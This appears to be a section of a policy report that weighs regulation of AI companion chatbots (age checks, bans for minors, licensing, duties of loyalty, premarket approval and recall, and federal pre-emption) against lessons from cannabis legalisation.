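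The main federal proposal is Senator Josh Hawley's GUARD Act. It would ban AI companions for under-18s and require every chatbot to disclose that it is neither human nor a licensed professional. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, 2026, as Hawley's office (2026) announced in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*. The full Senate does not appear to have voted on it.

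Other bills are competing for Congress's time. In June the House voted 267 to 117 to pass its own package on children's online safety, without the duty of care that senators wanted (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). In August a Senate committee advanced four proposals, some on chatbots, that clash with the House package (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

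Italy's data protection authority used privacy law against Replika's developer, Luka. In February 2023 it ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. Luka said that it excluded minors, but the authority found that the company had no way of checking users' ages and judged the checks it introduced later to be inadequate. Luka's failure to enforce its own age limit was easier to prove than harm to a child.

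### How age assurance works

Age assurance is any method of establishing a user's age. The simplest is self-declaration, in which the user types a date of birth. It costs almost nothing and collects little personal data, but a 10-year-old can get past it by entering an earlier date.

A document check is the closest equivalent to showing identification at the till. The user photographs a passport or driving licence and takes a selfie, and software compares the two faces. The check is accurate about age if the document is genuine and belongs to the user. But many teenagers and some adults have no such document, and the company or its contractor receives a copy, whereas a shop clerk only glances at the card. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a contractor's system and might have obtained photographs of identity documents that about 70,000 users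 had submitted in disputes over their age. A leak from a companion app could also link a person's name to their private conversations.

Facial age estimation does not require an identity document. A model trained on photographs of people of known age estimates a person's age from their face without identifying them. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such systems. On one set of photographs, the most accurate was off by about three years on average. Errors were usually larger for women's faces.

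An average error of three years matters a lot when most of the difficult cases are within three years of the limit. The table shows what share of people a system would accept as adults, assuming its errors follow a bell curve and average three years in size. In the first column, the system accepts anyone who looks 18 or over. In the second, it requires an estimate of at least 25, as a cautious shop might.

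| True age | Accepted if estimate is 18 or over | Accepted if estimate is 25 or over |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 21% | 0.4% |
| 17 | 40% | 2% |
| 20 | 70% | 9% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 91% |

The lower threshold lets in two-fifths of 17-year-olds. The higher one stops nearly all of them but sends 91 percent of 20-year-olds to a second check, usually with a document. Some suppliers report smaller errors for teenagers, which would lower both figures but not remove the trade-off. Minors can also try again in better light or ask an older sibling to face the camera.

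A company can also infer age from behaviour. OpenAI began doing this for ChatGPT in January 2026, using signals such as how old an account is, when its owner is active and what age they gave. It applies stricter settings to accounts it judges to belong to minors, and lets adults it has misjudged correct the mistake with a selfie. This method keeps working after sign-up, so it might detect a child using a parent's tablet.

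A system that guesses users' ages will wrongly flag many adults, because most users are adults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and the system flags 80 percent of the minors and 5 percent of the adults. It will flag 80 minors and 45 adults, so more than a third of the people it asks for proof of age will be adults. A flagged adult loses little on a general assistant, but on a companion closed to minors she loses access until she proves her age. The system also misses 20 of the 100 minors, who carry on as before. And it has to analyse users' conversations or habits, which reduces privacy even for people it never flags.

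The last option moves the check to the device. A parent enters the child's age when setting up a phone, and the operating system then tells each app whether its user is a minor. California passed a law of this kind in 2025, due to take effect in 2027. Apps collect no documents, but the signal is wrong if someone entered the wrong age during setup or if a child uses an adult's device.

### A ban on minors' use

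Branch, of Public Citizen, argues for banning emotionally immersive companions for minors, especially those that talk to a child in private without adult oversight. He points out that the law already keeps minors from alcohol, tobacco and gambling because they are worse than adults at judging risk. With companions, the seller also profits from the child's attachment. The main federal law on children's privacy online gives strong protection only to those under 13, which leaves out most of the teenagers who use companions.

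His comparison with alcohol and tobacco is fair within limits, but he also relies on evidence that the brain develops into the mid-twenties, which would justify a ban for 23-year-olds too. The evidence of harm is a bigger problem. The largest trials of chatbots recruited adults and found small average effects. Nobody has run a comparable trial with 14-year-olds, for good ethical reasons, so the case for a ban rests on lawsuits, surveys and general views about adolescence. Legislators have often acted on less evidence to protect children, and they could repeal a mistaken ban but not reverse a death.

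The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose supporters include large technology companies, opposes the GUARD Act. Its paper *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) argues that companions can help minors as tutors, coaches or a place to practise social skills, and that most young people treat them as tools. ITIF also argues that accurate age checks burden every adult's privacy and speech, while teenagers can get around many of the less accurate ones. It objects too that the bill has no provision for parental consent and treats 13-year-olds and 16-year-olds alike.

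The point about tools supports a narrow ban better than it supports no ban. A law could bar minors from romantic and friendship apps but let them use a general assistant with its relationship-seeking reduced. The GUARD Act does not clearly do this, and civil-liberties groups have criticised its language as too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. If "companion" included ordinary assistants, minors would lose a lot of homework help.

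ITIF is right that some teenagers will get around any age check, but Quebec's higher age limit for cannabis seems to have slowed use even though 19-year-olds could still buy it illegally or through friends. A check that stops most casual users of AI companions may be worth having. It will do least for determined users, who are more likely to be attached to a companion already, and it may push them towards smaller apps with fewer safeguards. Branch's proposals for crisis intervention by trained people and for independent testing would still cover those who stayed on a regulated product.

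ITIF expects courts to strike the bill down on free speech grounds, but the precedents are mixed. The Supreme Court rejected California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, then upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites in 2025. The video game case looks closer, because the Texas law concerned material that states may lawfully keep from minors, and sympathetic conversation is not in that category. However, a court might treat a companion as a product with a dangerous design.

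ITIF's case is strongest on parents, who know whether their child uses a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation or to avoid everyone else. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) would rely on parental controls and an optional "child flag" set on the device, which apps with age-restricted content would have to check. She credits a rival Senate bill, the CHATBOT Act, with letting parents set time limits and switch off rewards and push notifications. Mullin (2026), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objects even to that bill in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*.

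Such controls depend on parents using them. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 41 percent of children who used AI said no parent had talked to them about using it safely. Of those who had seen something from a chatbot that they felt was wrong for their age, only a third had told a trusted adult. The children with the most reason to confide in a chatbot may be the ones whose parents are least likely to find the settings. Protective settings should therefore be on by default, and parents should be able to relax them for older teenagers. This would still require a way to identify which users are children.

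## Who may sell, and when rules are made

Age checks, reminders and limits on promotion leave sales to for-profit companies. If selling for profit intensifies use (premise 1), a government could also decide who may sell. Several places have legalised cannabis without opening an ordinary market for it. Most similar arrangements for AI companions are still proposals, and they may become harder to adopt as the industry grows.

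### Between a ban and an open market

Mark Kleiman, a drug-policy scholar at New York University who died in 2019, argued for "grudging toleration" of vices such as cannabis and alcohol. According to the New York Times article *The Real Problem With Legal Weed*, quoted by the university's Marron Institute, he meant that they should be legal but tightly restricted, and generally seen as barely acceptable.

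He objected to the industry. In a passage quoted by Mother Jones, he argued that legal cannabis companies would depend on excessive use for most of their sales, so their marketing would aim to create and maintain addiction. This is premise 2 and its consequence. He preferred to let people grow cannabis, use it and give it away, but not sell it. Under that policy, he expected no billboards and some illegal sales, which the police would mostly ignore.

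Kleiman was also one of eight drug-policy researchers who advised Vermont through RAND. In *Options and Issues Regarding Marijuana Legalization*, Caulkins, Kilmer and colleagues (2015) told the state that it had options other than prohibition and the commercial model of Colorado and Washington. A legal system can vary in who supplies the drug, what rules the suppliers follow, what they may sell and at what price. RAND's full report set out 12 ways of organising supply, according to The Washington Post's *A dozen ways to legalize the marijuana supply chain* (2015). The table shows the main types, with the nearest equivalent for companions.

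| Supplier | Example | How it works | Nearest equivalent for companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home growers | Washington, DC | Adults grow a few plants and may give cannabis away | Running an open-weight model at home |
| Non-profit clubs | Germany | Members grow cannabis together and share it | A co-operative or charity that runs a companion |
| State shops | Quebec | A public company runs the legal shops | A companion run by a health service |
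| Tightly licensed supply | Uruguay | A few licensed growers supply pharmacies, which sell to registered buyers | A few companies licensed to offer companions |
| Open market | Colorado | Licensed companies compete for adult customers | The present market |

Caulkins (2014) thought state-run shops might be the most effective model, but he doubted that an American state could open them. Federal law would probably override a state law that had the state sell cannabis, and both moral conservatives and libertarians disliked the idea. So the federal ban may have ruled out the least commercial kind of shop, though it failed to stop private ones.

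A state-owned seller still has an incentive to sell more. Many American states run lotteries and advertise them heavily because they need the revenue. An article from UCLA therefore proposes that the health service, not the revenue agency, should run any state cannabis monopoly.

### Public and private shops in Canada

Canada's provinces and territories differ in whether their cannabis shops are public, private or a mixture. Goodman, Dann and Abramovici (2026) compared the three arrangements in *Higher risk cannabis use indicators among people living in Canada*, using survey answers from 7,238 people who had used cannabis in the past year. All three researchers work for Health Canada, the federal health department.

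| Share of past-year users who | Public only | Public and private | Private only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used at least weekly (excludes purely medical users) | 37.4% | 44.2% | 47.5% |
| Used inhaled extracts, such as vape cartridges | 38.8% | 44.1% | 51.7% |
| Drove soon after using | 15.8% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Had an adverse health effect | 29.4% | 30.3% | 30.2% |

After the team adjusted for age, sex, income, education, mental health and other characteristics, the odds of weekly use were still 42 percent higher where all shops were private than where all were public. Daily use followed a similar pattern, but with smaller differences. Adverse effects did not differ.

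Public shops also had disadvantages. Users in places with only public shops were more likely to buy mainly from illegal sellers, although just 3.3 percent of users in the whole survey did so. They were also more likely to combine cannabis with other drugs.

These figures fit premise 1 but are weak evidence that private ownership causes heavier use. They come from surveys in 2023 and 2024, so they can't show whether people in the private-only provinces already used cannabis more often before the shops opened. Quebec has far more people than the other places with only public shops, so the first column mostly describes Quebec. It also has fewer shops per person than other provinces, a higher minimum age and a ban on vape pens, any of which could lower use. The vape pen ban alone might explain most of the difference in extracts. The surveys also relied on self-reported use.

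Where public and private sellers coexist, weekly use is closer to the figure for places with only private sellers. Public ownership, if it matters at all, may matter only when it keeps private sellers out.

### Public, non-profit and licensed companions

A publicly funded companion would be fairly cheap to run. Computing for Character.AI cost roughly 58 cents a month per user in 2026. At that rate, a public service with a million users would spend about $7 million a year on computing, plus the cost of staff. A provider that pays for every message and earns nothing from it has no reason to prolong conversations. It might even cut them too short, which would be hard on a widower who is content with his companion.

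Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost. A health service that ran a companion would hold records of people's most intimate conversations, and the people with the most to confide might avoid it. A government could instead fund an independent charity to run one, but charities can become more commercial. OpenAI, for example, began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm four years later to raise money.

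The Canadian figures also suggest that a public companion would do little if commercial ones stayed on the market. Quebec could keep private sellers out because no legal shops existed before 2018. Doing the same for companions would mean closing legal services that millions of people already use.

A licence is more practical. A regulator could require one from any company above a certain size and withdraw it for serious breaches, as cannabis regulators can. The conditions could cover how a company earns money as well as how its chatbot behaves. For example, the regulator could refuse to license companions that sell credits. But a licence is valuable, which gives its holders a reason to lobby against new competitors and stricter conditions.

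A duty of loyalty would change what sellers owe users without restricting who may sell. In a closely similar proposal for cannabis, quoted by the blog Conversable Economist (2019), shop clerks would no longer earn commission, would be trained to recognise cannabis use disorder and would have a legal duty to advise customers in the customers' own interests. Customers might also have to set themselves a weekly or monthly quota, which shops would enforce.

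Several American bills would impose a similar duty on AI companion companies. According to Bernstein's brief for Brookings, a Virginia bill would forbid them to put engagement ahead of users' well-being, and a North Carolina bill would forbid them to foster emotional dependence, without listing particular features. Bernstein thinks such a duty would work more slowly than a ban but could protect adults as well as children.

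ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* argues that the duty of loyalty is too vague because case law has not defined it, so companies afraid of being sued might make companions harder for everyone to use. Legislators could reduce this risk by naming some clear breaches, such as training a model to lengthen sessions. An advantage of the duty over fixed limits is that it can require different treatment for different people. A loyal company would help the student who keeps deleting her companion to stop using it, but might leave the widower alone.

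### Approval and recall

Bernstein notes that American companies must show a drug or medical device is safe before they sell it, but release most software without any such test. She thinks the evidence that heavy screen use and social media harm children has made this difference impossible to justify.

Regulators currently treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. An AI companion sold for friendship therefore escapes review, however much it affects users' health. Bernstein would judge software by its impact instead. She points out that regulators already widened the category in 2013, when they began treating software as a device in its own right.

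Under her proposal, a company launching a companion would first have to show that the product has guardrails against dangerous conversations, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. The company would then report harms and changes in how people use the product, including hours of use. For companions already on sale, she relies on recall, which would let a regulator take an unsafe product off the market until the company fixed it. The FDA, the FTC or a new agency could hold this power.

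Most recalls of drugs, devices and cars are voluntary, because companies know that the regulator could force a recall. Software is easier to recall than a physical product. Carmakers already fix some defects by updating the vehicle's software, and an AI companion company could disable a harmful feature the same way.

Bernstein argues that proposals to ban companions for minors are recalls, because companies could return to that market with a safer product. This is true only if companies have a way to prove the product is safe. Unless regulators said what evidence they would accept and approved ethical ways of collecting it, as they do for children's medicines, a recall for minors would amount to a permanent ban.

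The main objection to premarket approval is that it would suppress useful products. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), an earlier article by Bernstein, says that the required process takes about nine years for drugs and seven for devices. Both are longer than the four years ChatGPT has existed. Meta tested each new version of its characters for a week, so even a six-month review would delay updates far longer than its current testing does. Small companies would struggle most with the cost, which would favour the largest ones. And people would not know to complain about the absence of a product that might have eased their loneliness.

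Review need not take that long, though. A regulator could require a four-week trial like Kirk and colleagues' for new companions and major changes, while letting companies fix errors freely. The FDA already lets makers of some AI medical devices agree with it in advance which updates won't need a new review.

The burden of proof would matter more than the timetable. Average effects on wellbeing have been close to zero in trials so far, so almost any companion would pass if a regulator required only "no detectable harm", and none would pass if it required proof that a companion never displaces a friendship. Trials are best at detecting common effects, such as growing attachment, while user reports after launch are better at finding rare ones.

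Recall avoids most of the delay but can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Bernstein herself notes that adults in relationships with companions have been very distressed when an update changed the companion's personality. A cannabis user whose usual product disappears can buy a similar one, but someone who has confided in one character for two years can't replace it that way, as the Chinese users who lost theirs in July discovered. Except in an emergency, a recall should change a companion gradually and let users keep their conversations.

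### Supply outside the rules

Kleiman argued in *The Public-Health Case for Legalizing Marijuana*, published in National Affairs, that differences between states would undermine strict rules. Because cannabis is compact and easy to smuggle, he expected it to flood from looser states into those with tight rules or high taxes.

Legal shops have taken much of the cannabis trade but not all of it. In a Massachusetts survey described by the cannabis magazine High Times, people bought an average of 74 percent of their cannabis from legal sources. The figure was 65 percent for flower and 55 percent for hash, and price was the main reason for buying elsewhere. High Times' *Massachusetts Marijuana Repeal* (2026) concludes that a quarter of what consumers bought came from the illegal trade, but the survey averaged each person's share without accounting for how much they bought. If heavy users care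 more about saving money, the illegal share by weight would be higher.

For companions, the closest equivalent of a smuggler is a foreign company, which could serve a whole country from one server without carrying anything across a border. Bernstein replies that Apple and Google distribute the vast majority of apps that Americans use, so the law could require them to remove companions that break the rules. Payment companies could refuse to process subscriptions, as a 2006 law requires them to do for online gambling. Neither measure would reach a free companion that people use through a web browser, but they would still deter many casual users, who are unlikely to look for a foreign website.

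Attachment may also keep people with regulated companies. Illegal cannabis is a close substitute for legal cannabis and often cheaper, whereas switching to an offshore companion means starting a new relationship. So a rule that makes a companion slightly less clingy would probably drive away few users, while one that shuts it down would send them all looking for a replacement at once.

Open-weight models are harder to control, because nobody can recall a file that people have already downloaded. A skilled hobbyist could make such a model more relationship-seeking, as Kirk and colleagues did. Regulators would have to tolerate this, much as Kleiman would have tolerated home growing, since no company profits from it.

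The rules can still cover companies that charge for a service built on an open-weight model, whether the model runs on their servers or on the user's phone.

### Whether a market defends itself

People who favour early rules often argue that a market becomes hard to restrict once it is established, because companies can spend their earnings on lobbying, workers depend on the jobs and governments come to rely on the taxes. Massachusetts voters tested part of this claim in November 2026, when they decided whether to end recreational cannabis sales.

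The industry was defending a market with $1.65 billion in sales in 2025, according to High Times. The state and its municipalities had collected close to $1.9 billion by the middle of that year. In April 2026, four retailers asked the state's highest court to strike the question from the ballot (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Cannabis Shops Sue to Block Massachusetts Adult-Use Repeal*). In October, 62 legislators from both parties, including the House Speaker and the Senate President, came out in favour of keeping sales legal (Angell, 2026, *Dozens Of Massachusetts Lawmakers Urge Voters To Keep Marijuana Sales Legal*).

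But the industry did not get this result by outspending the repeal side. By the end of August it had raised about $1.54 million, less than a tenth of one percent of a year's sales. SAM Action, the national group behind repeal, had committed nearly $3.2 million, according to MJBizDaily's *Campaign to criminalize Massachusetts cannabis sales heavily outspending opposition* (2026). The industry's side spent more in October, but the repeal side still accounted for more than $3.7 million of the nearly $6.5 million total, according to Claflin, Lisinski and Wolman's *Supporters And Opponents Of Massachusetts Anti-Marijuana Ballot Question* (2026).

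More than 75 percent of voters rejected repeal (Ruiz-Macias, 2026, *How Massachusetts Voters Decided on Nine Ballot Questions*). Jobs can't explain that margin either, because the industry employs nearly 15,000 people in a state where about 2.5 million voted in the 2022 midterms.

The campaign group NORML takes the vote as proof that there is no "buyer's remorse". NORML's *Massachusetts Overwhelmingly Rejects Marijuana Legalization Repeal Measure* (2026) quotes the group's deputy director, who says that more voters support legalisation now than a decade ago. NORML is not neutral, but the figures support its claim. In 2016, 54 percent voted to legalise, and in a February 2026 poll, four months before the industry launched its campaign, 63 percent opposed repeal. Many voters had probably lived with the shops for eight years and found them acceptable.

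People can be both satisfied with an arrangement and locked into it, because they may come to like it partly through growing used to it. In 1990, Alaskans voted 54 to 46 to make possession a crime again. Alaska had legal possession but no licensed shops, so there was no industry to defend it and voters had no shops to lose. The contrast with the later vote suggests that a market makes legalisation harder to reverse, but the two votes were 36 years apart, and Americans became much more favourable to cannabis in between.

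The ballot also limited voters to keeping the market as it was, or closing it and ending the right to grow cannabis at home. They could not vote for state shops, a potency cap or tighter limits on marketing. The result therefore shows that Massachusetts voters reject a ban on sales, but not that they would reject stricter rules.

The industry's influence is easier to see in disputes that attract less attention, such as the one over potency caps in Washington State. A proposal to close every shop is widely noticed, but the public barely follows technical questions in which a few companies have a lot at stake. UCLA's article anticipated this influence when it asked why anyone should expect high taxes and tight marketing limits to survive industry opposition when they had not for alcohol.

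Quebec, by contrast, raised its minimum age only 15 months after legalisation. Its shops were publicly owned, so no private retailers stood to lose the younger customers. But a new government had also promised the change, so this one case can't show that public ownership made it easier.

### Lobbying and federal pre-emption

Makers of dedicated companion apps are weaker than the cannabis industry, since they earn little and the best known of them went bankrupt. Companies that make general assistants are stronger. They include some of the richest in the world, and some have already lobbied over chatbot safety laws, as McQue reported. In 2025, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light national rules for AI, with more than $100 million. The fund covers AI policy in general, but it has more than 60 times what the Massachusetts cannabis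 industry had raised by August.

Users may also defend a product. In 2023, Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika, then restored it for existing customers after an outcry. Bernstein argues for acting early partly because of this kind of attachment, since new norms and dependencies form every month and later changes will hurt more people. Cannabis users have habits too, but few would be as attached to a particular brand.

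The companies' most effective defence might be pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state ones. States have licensed cannabis shops despite stricter federal law. For AI companions, state law is stricter, because states have passed companion laws and Congress has not. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that Bernstein describes as an attempt to ban states from regulating AI.

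An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration has to persuade Congress to override the law or a court to strike it down. The order called for federal legislation that would leave state child safety laws in place. That exception would protect many of the companion laws' provisions for minors, but not necessarily those for adults. States have continued to legislate, including Washington, whose companion law dates from March 2026.

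Companies reasonably complain about having to comply with twelve different laws. Congress could respond with a national minimum that states may exceed, which would protect users everywhere. A national maximum would end the differences between states that let researchers compare policies. Much of what we know about cannabis markets comes from places such as Quebec that chose different rules from their neighbours.

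Waiting gives regulators better evidence but leaves them facing a stronger industry. Governments have often started with strict cannabis rules and relaxed them, as Ontario did with its limit on shops, but tightening rules has been slower. Congress took seven years to correct its definition of hemp, and the industry is still trying to delay the change. This favours starting with rules that cost companies little and improve the evidence. If companies had to report hours of use and serious incidents now, legislators could decide on approval or licensing in a few years with better information.
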